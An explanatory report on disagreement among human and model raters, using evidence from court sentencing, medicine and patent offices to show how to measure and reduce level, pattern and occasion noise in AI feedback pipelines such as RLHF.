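# Reducing disagreement among human evaluators: evidence from courts, medicine and patent offices, and its use in AI feedback pipelines

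## What evaluator noise is and where it enters AI training

Evaluator noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. It can be large, as an experiment showed in the spring of 1974, when fifty federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont passed sentence on identical files. One file described a union official convicted at trial of extortionate lending and related tax offenses. The most lenient judge gave him three years in prison, the most severe gave him twenty years and a $65,000 fine, and the median was ten years. Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, found that the judges mostly had no consensus, so the disagreement could not be attributed to a few outliers. In 16 of the 20 cases representing the courts' ordinary caseload, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison at all.

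Companies that train AI models depend on similar judgments. People, and increasingly other AI models, compare a model's answers and pick the better one, and the company uses those choices to train the model further. In this report, a rater is any person or AI model that judges a case, including judges, doctors, patent examiners and paid annotators. Courts, hospitals and patent offices have spent decades trying to get their raters to agree, using written guidelines, checklists, reference cases and second opinions. Their long experience shows what these methods achieve, and what sometimes goes wrong even when they increase agreement.

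### Noise, bias and the arithmetic of error

Bias is an average error in one direction. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their 2021 book *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use a shooting range to explain how bias differs from noise. A team is biased if its shots land close together but well away from the bull's-eye, and noisy if its shots scatter all around the bull's-eye. A team can be both biased and noisy.

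The two add up in a simple way, which Kahneman described to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, as trivial and yet extremely important:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The left-hand side is the average of the squared distances between the judgments and the right answer. Noise, on the right-hand side, is the standard deviation of the judgments, the usual measure of their spread around their mean.

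Suppose the right score for an answer is 5 on a ten-point scale, and four raters give it 5, 7, 7 and 9. Their errors are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the mean squared error is 6. The raters' mean score is 7, so the bias is 2 and its square is 4. The remaining 2 is noise squared. Training that brought all four raters to 7 would remove the noise and reduce the mean squared error to 4. But training could also produce perfect agreement on 9, perhaps because the person running it likes that sort of answer, and the mean squared error would then rise to 16.

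Averaging many such scores would remove most of the noise but leave the bias of 2 unchanged, so noise matters less when many judgments are combined into one result. The formula also treats scores that are too high and too low by the same amount as equally bad. This convention is a poor fit for cancer diagnosis, where a missed cancer is usually worse for the patient than a false alarm.

Kahneman and colleagues divide noise by source. Level noise is variation because some raters are harsher than others across all cases. Among American asylum judges who were assigned cases at random, one admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Pattern noise is variation because raters weigh particular kinds of case differently. Sunstein's example, in The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), is a judge who is reluctant to grant disability benefits for depression but not for chronic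 pain, and a colleague who leans the opposite way. Occasion noise is variation in one rater's judgments of the same case at different times, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days, an example from strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. Kahneman and colleagues' book counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise, as Los Angeles Review of Books' *Noise* explains, but it is easier to keep them separate because testing for occasion noise requires the same rater to judge the same case twice.

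A language model in ordinary use can give different answers to the same question, because it draws each word at random from a list of probable ones. Sunstein's claim to The Regulatory Review that algorithms cannot be noisy, because they give the same answer every time, is true of a fixed formula but not of a model used this way. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), three small open models scored the same translations five times. All three showed occasion noise, and the spread for Llama-3.1-8B was nearly five times that of the steadiest model. An engineer can stop this variation by making the model always choose its most probable word, but the repeated answer may still be wrong.

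### The steps of a feedback pipeline

A feedback pipeline is the process that collects judgments of AI outputs and uses them to train or test a model. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its three standard stages. First, a pretrained model learns from examples of good answers. Next, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, the first model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Human judgment also enters this process outside the feedback step.

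Evaluator noise first enters with the prompts, the questions and tasks that the model will practice on. The choice of prompts determines which disagreements can arise. Evaluators will disagree far more about advice on a failing marriage than about answers to arithmetic problems. The model then generates two or more answers to each prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, advises collecting judgments on answers from the current family of models, since models write differently and judgments of another model's habits transfer less well.

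Then somebody writes instructions for the raters. Lambert describes buyers and data vendors agreeing on detailed documents that set priorities and cover many corner cases. He says the first weeks of delivery go partly to calibration, and the buyer later throws out much of the data from that period. By contrast, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, describe raters who judge which output is better, typically with limited instructions. Both accounts are probably accurate for different buyers, but companies are secretive about this part of the work, so it is hard to know which is typical.

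Raters can follow good instructions and still disagree. Buyl and colleagues imagine a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating, and three sensible principles for the reply: be accurate, refer the user to an expert, and reduce the user's anxiety. Raters who rank these principles differently will prefer different replies without breaking any rule. This is pattern noise, the same kind of disagreement the disability judges had over depression and chronic pain.

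Raters can score answers or compare them. On a scale of 1 to 7, one rater's 5 may be another's 3, which is level noise. Comparisons avoid this problem because a rater who is equally harsh on both answers still picks the same winner, but they do not reduce pattern noise or occasion noise. Developers commonly use comparisons. Even when raters record how strongly they prefer one answer, for instance on an eight-point scale, developers usually reduce the verdict to a choice of A or B before training the reward model.

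The reward model gives every answer a number, r. The standard assumption ties those numbers to the raters' choices like this:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two rewards are equal, the predicted split is 50–50. A gap of 1 predicts that about 73% of raters will choose A, and a gap of 2 predicts about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones, so a 73–27 split among raters becomes a gap of about 1, whatever caused the split. A quarter of the raters may have been careless, or they may have cared more about the user's anxiety. Later training cannot recover the cause from the gap.

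Many developers now replace some or all of the human raters with a model judge, an AI model that receives the answers and instructions for judging them. They do this largely because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a model's costs less than a cent. The instructions may be general principles or a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one particular prompt, often drafted by another model. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the method that started this line of work, has a model choose the better of two answers according to a principle drawn at random from a written list. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the company's current document, is a long description of how its Claude models should behave, and it lists several Claude models among its authors. According to Anthropic's announcement,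 *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

In an AI feedback pipeline, human judgment goes into writing the text that a model will apply, rather than into comparing two answers. If a phrase in that text is vague, a thousand human raters would read it in many different ways and produce noisy labels, while a single model judge will tend to read it in one way, so any error in that reading affects every label.

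That fits Lambert's rule of thumb that human data is high in noise and low in bias, while model feedback is the reverse. But there is some reason to doubt that human data is low in bias. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from two collections of human ratings. This flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that the inconsistency pushes ratings in a particular direction instead of canceling out.

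In the last step, developers train the model against the reward model or the model judge, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. They then repeat the cycle with new prompts and new judgments. Buyl and colleagues compare raters' discretion with that of court judges and count review and oversight among the differences. Legal precedent builds up case by case, with time for review and correction, whereas a choice that raters made in training can reappear at once in millions of conversations.

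### Three institutions, and whether the right answer ever arrives

In American federal courts, a single district judge decides the sentence, which is a quantity such as a prison term, a probation term, a fine, or some mixture of these. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) describes the judge's discretion before sentencing guidelines took effect in November 1987 as "enormous and virtually unreviewable". Nothing ever settles whether a sentence was correct. Whether the offender committed another crime bears on only one purpose of punishment, and people disagree about the purposes. Anderson and colleagues studied only differences between judges, partly to avoid that argument. Those differences have persisted in some places since the reform. *The Impact of the Identity of the Judge on Sentencing* (2021), from TRAC, a research center at Syracuse University,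 found wide gaps between judges in some courthouses and others where the judges largely agreed.

In medicine the rater is a doctor and the verdict is usually a category, such as cancer or no cancer, or a grade of severity. Kahneman and colleagues list skin cancer, breast cancer, heart disease, tuberculosis and pneumonia among the conditions on which doctors differ over the same patient, and they describe psychiatry as especially bad. A biopsy can often settle whether a radiologist read a scan correctly, though there is no biopsy for depression. Doctors mostly order biopsies when a scan looks suspicious, so false alarms are discovered sooner than misses. The biopsy result also depends on a pathologist's judgment.

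Patent offices fall somewhere in between. An examiner compares an application with earlier inventions and grants a patent if the new one differs enough to deserve protection. The outcome depends significantly on which examiner gets the file, according to a study that Kahneman and colleagues quote. A court may later strike down a granted patent, which is something of a correction, but few patents reach a court, and the court is also exercising judgment. Patent law does have a higher authority that can decide what the rule means, although no laboratory test can show whether an invention was obvious.

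This difference limits what anyone can learn from a reform. Kahneman and colleagues ask readers to picture the shooting-range targets from behind, where the holes are visible but the bull's-eye is not, so nobody can tell whether a tight cluster is on the mark. Sentencing researchers are always in this position. They can show that judges moved closer together after a new guideline, and that the average sentence went up or down, but they cannot show that the new average is nearer the right one without first taking a position on what punishment is for. A radiology department that gets its doctors to agree, by contrast, can check their readings against biopsies.

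AI feedback contains all of these situations, sometimes within one batch of prompts. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, or whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g, so these tasks have little need for a rater. Judging whether a reply breaks a company's safety policy is more like deciding a patent question, because the policy's owner can rule on it. Deciding how much comfort to include with bad news is more like choosing a criminal sentence. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates rater error from items on which more than one rating is reasonable, because treating reasonable disagreement as error can mislead a developer about which model judge is better.

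Evaluator errors are easier to identify when questions have right answers, as a small audit in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026) shows. Two people labeled 60 answers without knowing what a model judge had decided. They agreed on 52, and after adjudication of the other eight, the model judge matched the final labels on 50. All ten of its errors were rejections of correct answers that used different words, names or units. It rejected ten of the 26 correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. This one-sided pattern is bias, and asking the same judge again would probably have produced much the same errors. If the 60 items had been replies to a grieving user, with no right answers to check against, the same ten disagreements would not have shown whether the model judge or the people were wrong.

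## Measuring disagreement before trying to reduce it

Raters can disagree because a few are unusually harsh or because raters in general value different things. A remedy for one cause does little for the other, so it helps to measure the disagreement before trying to reduce it. Sentencing researchers have measured disagreement either by giving many judges the same file or by comparing judges who were randomly assigned real cases. Judges account for 55% of the variation in sentences in one estimate and 11% in another.

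### Many judges, one file

In the 1974 Second Circuit study, every judge had the same files, so differences between offenders could not explain the differences between sentences. The gap of 17 years in the extortion case made the study famous, but the type of disagreement matters more for anyone hoping to reduce it. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Presentencing, Inter-Judge, and Regional Disparity*, a later review of this research, most of the judges had fairly similar average sentences, and only a handful were consistently severe or lenient. They differed more in how they treated particular types of crime. Some were hard on white-collar offenders and easy on drug offenders, and others were the reverse. Anderson and colleagues note that long-serving judges were no closer to their colleagues than new ones. Judges used to sentencing councils, in which a judge confers with two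 others before deciding, were no closer either.

Forst and Wellford measured both kinds of disagreement in 1981, using 264 federal judges and a different set of hypothetical cases. Differences in the judges' overall severity (level noise) accounted for 21% of the variance in sentences, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Another 34% came from the interaction between judge and case (pattern noise), meaning that particular judges were harsh or lenient on particular cases. The offenses and offenders accounted for the remaining 45%, less than the 55% that came from differences between judges.

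Some of the disagreement was about what prison is for. Judges who stressed deterrence or keeping offenders off the streets gave sentences at least ten months longer on average than judges with other goals. Each judge saw each file only once, so some of the 34% may also have been occasion noise.

### Real cases, assigned at random

Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random. Over enough cases, every judge in a courthouse gets about the same mix of offenders, so a lasting difference in average sentence must come from the judges. Anderson and colleagues used this method and found that, just before the federal sentencing guidelines took effect, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. The gap later narrowed.

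The great advantage of this method is that it uses real sentences. But comparing averages can only detect level noise, the differences in judges' overall severity. A judge who is hard on drug dealers and a colleague who is hard on embezzlers may have identical averages, even though a defendant's sentence could depend heavily on which of them got the case.

Waldfogel (1997) estimated both kinds of noise from real cases in one federal district before the guidelines. The U.S. Sentencing Commission reports that he attributed 2.3% of the variance to the judges' overall severity and 9% to the interaction. The Commission concludes that hypothetical cases may exaggerate disparity in the actual caseload.

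Part of the difference may arise because the judges' share of the variance depends on how much the cases vary. In Forst and Wellford's experiment, judges accounted for 55% of the variance and cases for 45%. If equally inconsistent judges had faced a caseload with ten times the variance, their share would have dropped to 11% (55 out of 55 + 450). A real caseload probably varies more than a researcher's set of files, though perhaps not by that much.

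This cannot be the whole explanation, because it would have reduced both shares by the same factor, and the share for level noise fell by a factor of about nine while the share for pattern noise fell by a factor of about four. Geography may be one reason. A sample of 264 judges must have come from many districts, and sentencing customs differed between regions, whereas Waldfogel's judges all worked in one district. The setting probably mattered too. In court, lawyers argue for particular sentences and plea agreements can limit the judge's choice, which should make judges' sentences more alike. A judge reading a file alone has none of this, and the sentence is hypothetical.

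Random assignment tends to understate pattern noise. Each defendant is sentenced only once, so a researcher can detect pattern noise only across categories that appear in the records, such as drugs or fraud. If one judge is especially severe with people who betray an employer's trust, and nobody recorded that fact, the effect is counted as unexplained variation. Waldfogel's 9% is therefore probably too low, while Forst and Wellford's 34% is probably too high for everyday sentencing. Both studies found more pattern noise than level noise, so a developer who only checks whether some raters are too harsh may miss the larger source of disagreement.

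AI developers are better placed than sentencing researchers to measure disagreement, because they can show ten raters the same prompt and answers exactly as they appear in ordinary work instead of using hypothetical cases. They still risk exaggerating the disagreement if they choose cases for looking controversial.

### A worked example

Suppose three raters score four AI answers on a ten-point scale. Answers A and C are blunt, while B and D are gentle.

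| | A (blunt) | B (gentle) | C (blunt) | D (gentle) | Rater's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Rater 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Rater 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Answer's mean | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Level noise is calculated from the raters' means in the last column, which differ from the overall mean of 5 by −2, +1 and +1. The squares of these differences are 4, 1 and 1, so the level noise is their average, 2.

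Pattern noise is what remains after allowing for each rater's severity and each answer's mean. Rater 2 averages 1 point above the overall mean, and answer A has a mean of 4, so we would expect Rater 2 to give it a 5. The actual score was 6, so the remainder is +1. Across the four answers, Rater 2's remainders are +1, −1, +1 and −1. Rater 3's have the opposite signs, and Rater 1's are all zero. The squares of the twelve remainders are eight ones and four zeros, which average 0.67.

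We can check the result by measuring the total noise directly. The scores for answer A are 2, 6 and 4, and their average squared distance from 4 is 2.67. The other three answers happen to give the same figure, which equals the sum of 2 and 0.67.

Most of the noise in this example is level noise, which the developer can easily remove by adding 2 to all of Rater 1's scores and subtracting 1 from everyone else's. No similar adjustment works for Raters 2 and 3. Comparing their averages would show no difference, but they are 2 points apart on every answer because one likes bluntness and the other likes gentleness. Asking them to compare A with B would not help either, since Rater 2 would choose A and Rater 3 would choose B.

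To include occasion noise, suppose that each number in the table is the mean of two scores given a month apart, so that Rater 2's 6 for answer A was a 5 and then a 7. If the two scores in every pair were each 1 point from their mean, occasion noise would add 1 to the variance, and the total for a single score would be 2 + 0.67 + 1 = 3.67. With only one round of scoring, most of that extra variation would have looked like pattern noise. The developer might have spent a long time discussing bluntness and gentleness with the raters when some raters were just inconsistent.

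### Percentage agreement, kappa and intraclass correlation

Most studies of AI raters report a single number for agreement instead of splitting the noise into parts. The simplest such measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but makes raters look more consistent than they are, since two people who decide by tossing coins will agree about half the time.

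Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each verdict. If two raters each independently call a random 10% of answers harmful, they will both say "harmful" 1% of the time and both say "harmless" 81% of the time, so they will agree on 82% of the answers by chance.

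Kappa can therefore fall sharply when one verdict is rare. In each row below, two raters judge 100 answers and disagree about ten. Each rater calls five of those ten harmful.

| Both say harmful | Both say harmless | Disagree | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 85 | 10 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 89 | 10 | 90% | 89% | 0.11 |

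The low kappa in the last row is fair if the purpose is to find harmful answers, because the raters flagged eleven answers between them and agreed on only one. They may have been just as careful as the raters in the first row but had fewer clearly harmful answers to judge. This makes it hard to compare kappas from collections with different mixes of cases. The customary labels, which call any kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", don't adjust for the mix.

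The same thing happens with real data. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a test of whether models clear up unclear requests in computational science, compared model judges with human raters on 80 conversations. On one yes-or-no question, a judge matched the humans 87.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.64. On another, it matched them 83.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.20. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement on that question was about 80%.

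For scores on a scale, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from real differences between cases. In the worked example, with one round of scoring, the answers' means have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 2.67, so the share is 1/(1 + 2.67), or 27%. Statistical software would correct for the tiny sample and give 18%. It also offers a version that ignores level noise, which gives 40% for the same twelve scores. That version is suitable if the developer plans to adjust for each rater's severity, but a published figure means little unless readers know which version it is.

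Correlation is a poor substitute because it ignores level noise. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model judge that scores every answer about 0.3 points lower than people do on a 0-to-1 scale. Its correlation with the human scores could be 0.95 while its kappa was only 0.45.

### How well AI raters agree now

Agreement can be almost perfect when the question is narrow. For *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how AI systems controlling robots respond to physical risks, two experts checked specific points in each response, such as whether it identified the source of the danger. Their kappas were between 0.97 and 1.00. The researchers correctly calculated these from the experts' first, independent judgments rather than from the labels they agreed on afterward.

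Han and colleagues studied a somewhat harder task, in which three trained annotators used a reference answer to score each of 1,994 answers as correct, partly correct or wrong. The average kappa between two annotators was 0.80. When 54 AI models did the same task, half of them agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. The researchers call 23 of these models "human-like" and the other four, which did slightly better than that, "super-consistent". But a difference of about 0.02 in kappa could move a model from the middle of the human range into the super-consistent group, and that range was based on only three pairs of annotators.

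A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, so agreement between people is a useful comparison for a model judge but not an upper limit. Suppose two people each pick the better of two answers 87% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.87² + 0.13², or about 77%, of the time. A model that was always right would agree with each of them 87% of the time.

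Results are weaker where there is no reference answer. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 model judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human preferences between the answers. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human verdict 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was 0.51. Across all 21 judges, percentage agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa.

The paper is wrong to attribute this gap to balanced labels. Evenly balanced verdicts make chance agreement as low as possible (50% with two verdicts), but Gemini's figures imply chance agreement of about 69%, so some verdicts must have been much more common than others. Whatever the cause, a judge reported to have "85% agreement" on this test is only moderately better than chance.

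Model judges also disagree with one another. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, had three models from different companies score 200 sampled outputs for each of its measures. It reports Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works with any number of raters and with scores as well as categories. The lowest alpha for any measure was 0.42. Agreement on how the outputs ranked was nearly identical to agreement on their scores. If one judge had merely been harsher than the others, the rankings would have agreed much better than the scores, so most of the disagreement was pattern or occasion noise.

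### Expert judgments of research: TASTE

Judgments about which research is worth doing are among the hardest to measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose between proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers do. Agreement was 77% for people and 60% for the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Ten researchers scored proposals from an AI model. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between a researcher and the members of the other pair, who had not been in the same discussion. Agreement was 53% before discussion, about the level expected by chance. After discussion, it was 68% for judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence.

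Nearly all of the improvement depended on that selection. Across all judgments, agreement was 49% after discussion, slightly lower than before. Strong-confidence judgments made up 65 of the 353 comparisons. The team then kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least 2 points apart, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

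Selecting clear cases is a sensible way to build a test, because nobody can mark a model wrong on a question that experts answer at random. But the 77% applies only to pairs where one of the experts saw a clear winner. For an ordinary pair of proposals, 53% is the better estimate. A company that quoted the 77% but trained a model on all of the researchers' preferences would greatly overestimate the quality of its data.

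A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected to the comparison with models because the researchers had discussed the proposals and the models had not. A co-author accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after discussion. The human figure also depends on the method, since the 77% comes from comparing scores that two different people may have given to the two proposals. Agreement is 83% if one counts only pairs of proposals where the same outside researcher scored both, but just 50 pairs qualify.

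Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. When two proposals answered the same prompt, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Besides this bias, the models were noisy. Changing which proposal came first moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

The other models Baig and colleagues tested scored as low as 41%, and none did clearly better or worse than chance. Small differences in score mean little, because a judge guessing at random would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs. The test also measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better.

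Recordings of the discussions suggest why the experts disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal. In 23% they had different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave, and in 21% they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. More careful reading would remove the misreadings but not the other two causes of disagreement.

### A procedure for a feedback pipeline

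A developer could measure all three kinds of noise with a little over a thousand judgments. The numbers below are rules of thumb. A team with fewer raters should use all of them.

1. **Cases.** Draw 200 cases at random from the pipeline's own prompts and answers. If the true agreement between two raters is 80%, a sample of this size will usually come within 6 points of it. With 80 cases the margin is about 9 points, and kappa is less certain still. The kappa of 0.64 in *SCICONVBENCH* had a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.83. If an important verdict is rare, add about 50 cases likely to receive it and report them separately, because mixing them in would change kappa.

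2. **Raters.** Have three people judge every case without seeing one another's answers. Three raters give only three averages, which is too few to show how much severity varies, so have ten people judge the same 50 of the 200 cases. Those 50 provide a larger version of the table in the worked example and allow the same calculation of level and pattern noise.

3. **Repeats.** After at least two weeks, give each of the ten raters 20 of those cases again, mixed in with new ones so that they are harder to recognize. The whole exercise takes 450 + 500 + 200 = 1,150 judgments. At Lambert's prices for human comparisons, that is somewhere between about $1,000 and $12,000.

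4. **Model judges.** Run the model judge on all 200 cases, five times each, with the settings it will have in production. If it compares two answers, run it in both orders. Add a second model from another company if possible, since a judge that agrees perfectly with itself may still disagree with every other judge.

5. **Results.** Report percentage agreement and kappa together, with their margins of error and the number of times each verdict occurred. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) lists about half a dozen agreement measures in use in one field alone, and a reader who has the full counts can calculate another one if necessary. For scores, give level, pattern and occasion noise in points on the scale. Show how well people agree with one another next to how well the model agrees with them, on the same cases. If any cases were dropped, say how many and why, and give the agreement before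 they were dropped.

Once the pipeline is running, assigning cases at random lets the developer check for level noise with little extra work. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and each rater has judged 100 randomly assigned cases, chance alone will rarely put two raters' averages more than about half a point apart. A gap of a full point almost certainly means that one rater is harsher. The developer still needs to have raters judge the same cases from time to time, because two raters with equal averages may be rewarding opposite things.

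## Deciding which disagreement is error

A developer who has measured how much raters disagree still has to decide how much of the disagreement to remove. Disagreement that comes from carelessness can be removed without loss. But raters can also disagree because a question has two good answers, and forcing them to agree would then make the data more consistent but less accurate. Congress left this problem unsolved when it reformed federal sentencing in 1984. The law aimed to avoid "unwarranted" disparities between similar offenders, but as Anderson and colleagues point out, Congress never explained which disparities were unwarranted.

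### Disparity, proportionality and disproportionality

Anderson and colleagues separate three kinds of variation in criminal sentences. Disparity is the spread of sentences that one offender could get depending on which judges, prosecutors and other officials handled the case. Proportionality is variation justified by relevant differences between cases, such as a longer sentence for someone with a long criminal record. Disproportionality is variation between cases that no relevant difference justifies.

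Federal law punished crack cocaine more harshly than the same amount of powder. If every judge applied that law faithfully, there would be no disparity between judges, but their agreement would not show whether the extra punishment was proportional. That depends on whether the form of the drug should matter.

These definitions are useful only if researchers choose carefully which cases to call similar. In 1991 the Sentencing Commission compared similar cases from before and after its guidelines and found less disparity afterward. It had treated cases as similar if they matched on the factors that the guidelines treat as relevant. Anderson and colleagues object that the study therefore only confirmed that judges were following the guidelines more often.

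*Questioning Blackmun's Thesis* (2015), a simulation study of sentencing, gives an example of this problem. Suppose most judges take about two years off a robber's sentence if the gun was unloaded. A new guideline then adds time for using a gun, whether or not it was loaded, so robbers with unloaded guns get about two years more than before. A study that grouped cases by the guideline's categories would count the old discount as disparity and its removal as progress.

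Anderson and colleagues warn that sentences can be unwarranted even when all judges agree, if the system ignores facts that matter to a just sentence. The U.S. Supreme Court relied partly on this point in *Gall v. United States* (2007). Brian Gall had joined an ecstasy ring at 21, then left it on his own and changed his life. The trial judge gave him probation, although three codefendants who never withdrew had received 30, 35 and 36 months in prison. An appeals court thought the judge had neglected the risk of disparity. The Supreme Court disagreed and upheld the sentence, noting that the judge had also considered the need to avoid "unwarranted similarities" between people whose situations differed.

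Judges who all ignore a relevant fact can come closer to the right sentence than judges who weigh it erratically. Some critics of guidelines treat consistency and fairness as opposites. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote of the death penalty in 1994 that "a step toward consistency is a step away from fairness," but *Questioning Blackmun's Thesis* argues that this is often false. Mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance. Suppose that sentences for robbery with an unloaded gun are right on average but have a standard deviation of 6 years, so the mean squared error is 36. If a guideline has judges ignore that the gun was unloaded, and this makes the average sentence two years too long but reduces the standard deviation to 5, the mean squared error falls to 4 + 25 = 29.

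But that argument holds only if there is a right sentence, a single number that all equivalent cases share, and the article assumes there is one. When one judge wants to deter other robbers and another wants to rehabilitate this one, there is no agreed number for their sentences to be close to.

### Four causes, four remedies

Disparity between judges is unfair in itself, because a defendant gets one judge and cannot choose which. Nobody is in that position when raters score AI answers. A developer can show the same answer to ten people, and a split among them may help predict how users will react. The developer therefore needs a reason other than fairness to remove a disagreement, and whether such a reason exists depends on what caused the disagreement.

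Suppose a user asks whether to confront a coworker who keeps taking credit for her work, and two raters prefer different replies. If one of them skipped half of a reply, that is a mistake, and the developer should correct it or let other raters outvote it.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that when instructions ask for the more "helpful" reply, one rater can take this to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. The remedy is a clearer instruction, because averaging the verdicts would combine answers to three different questions.

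A third possibility is that the replies are almost the same and a rater has no preference, but the form requires a choice. The developer should let raters report a tie and keep ties out of training. Finally, both raters may have read carefully and understood the instruction the same way, but one values candor at work and the other values harmony. More training would only teach one of them to hide a view. Somebody has to decide which value the model should favor, or find a reply that respects both.

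### Answers without a preference

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that AI raters often do the same, and they propose four checks. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the answers, or compare a rater's verdicts on different items that involve the same value. A rater with a real preference should give roughly the same verdict each time.

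They applied the first check to PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people scored AI models' replies. In 44 cases, the same person had scored an identical reply from the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 at different times. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and another 14 reflected preferences that people had constructed on the spot. For instance, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

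These proportions apply only to large reversals, and they depend on the researchers' guesses about what the raters were thinking. A rater who clicked carelessly when judging the greeting would have looked much the same as one who had no opinion about it.

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in it that they considered equivalent in meaning. Most people rated both versions about the same, but 17% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

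The researchers' figures for the effect of removing inconsistent raters, 18.6% of majority verdicts flipped and a shift of 13.2 points, both appear too high. According to the paper's appendix, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when only the more consistent raters voted, and on another 11 prompts when only the less consistent raters voted. The 18.6% seems to come from adding these two counts, though the second measures the effect of removing the more consistent raters. The 13.2 points is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

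PluriHarms has a more serious problem in how it defines inconsistency. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the paper counted raters as inconsistent if their ratings varied a lot within a theme, such as self-harm, relative to how much their ratings varied overall. But Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts at every level from harmless to dangerous. A rater who gives 5 to a question about preventing self-injury and 95 to a request for methods is doing the job well but would count as inconsistent, while one who gives 80 to anything that mentions self-harm would look very consistent.

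This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters gave higher harm ratings. Like the Sentencing Commission in 1991, Ghafouri and colleagues built an assumption about which cases are alike into their measure. They showed that the choice of raters changes the verdicts, but not that the raters they removed were wrong or that removing them would produce a better reward model.

Li and colleagues interpret the same ratings in almost the opposite way, as evidence of different values. They had told raters to use their own values, and some of the differences were related to raters' traits. For example, people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. But raters' traits alone explained only 2.3% of the variance, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included. Li and colleagues say this is because most of the variance lies between prompts,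 where raters' traits could not explain it. Because no one rated the same prompt twice, nobody can tell how much of the remaining disagreement reflects lasting values and how much would disappear if the same people rated the prompts again.

### More than one acceptable answer

Raters can have firm preferences and still find several answers acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hidden Consensus* with 20 Malaysians and 107 prompts based on local online discussions. Three raters judged three AI answers to each prompt and could accept all, some or none of them. On 85 prompts (79%), more than one answer was accepted by at least two of the three raters. Keeping only the most popular answer would have discarded the others. On 44 prompts, no single answer was the most popular.

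The 79% figure does not show that people agreed about which answers were acceptable. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one answer with majority support.

The written reasons are better evidence of whether a disagreement is an error. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted an answer with pragmatic advice. Two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations, because it gave realistic options. Both answers were reasonable, and the participants were not being careless. A form that allowed only one choice would have hidden this.

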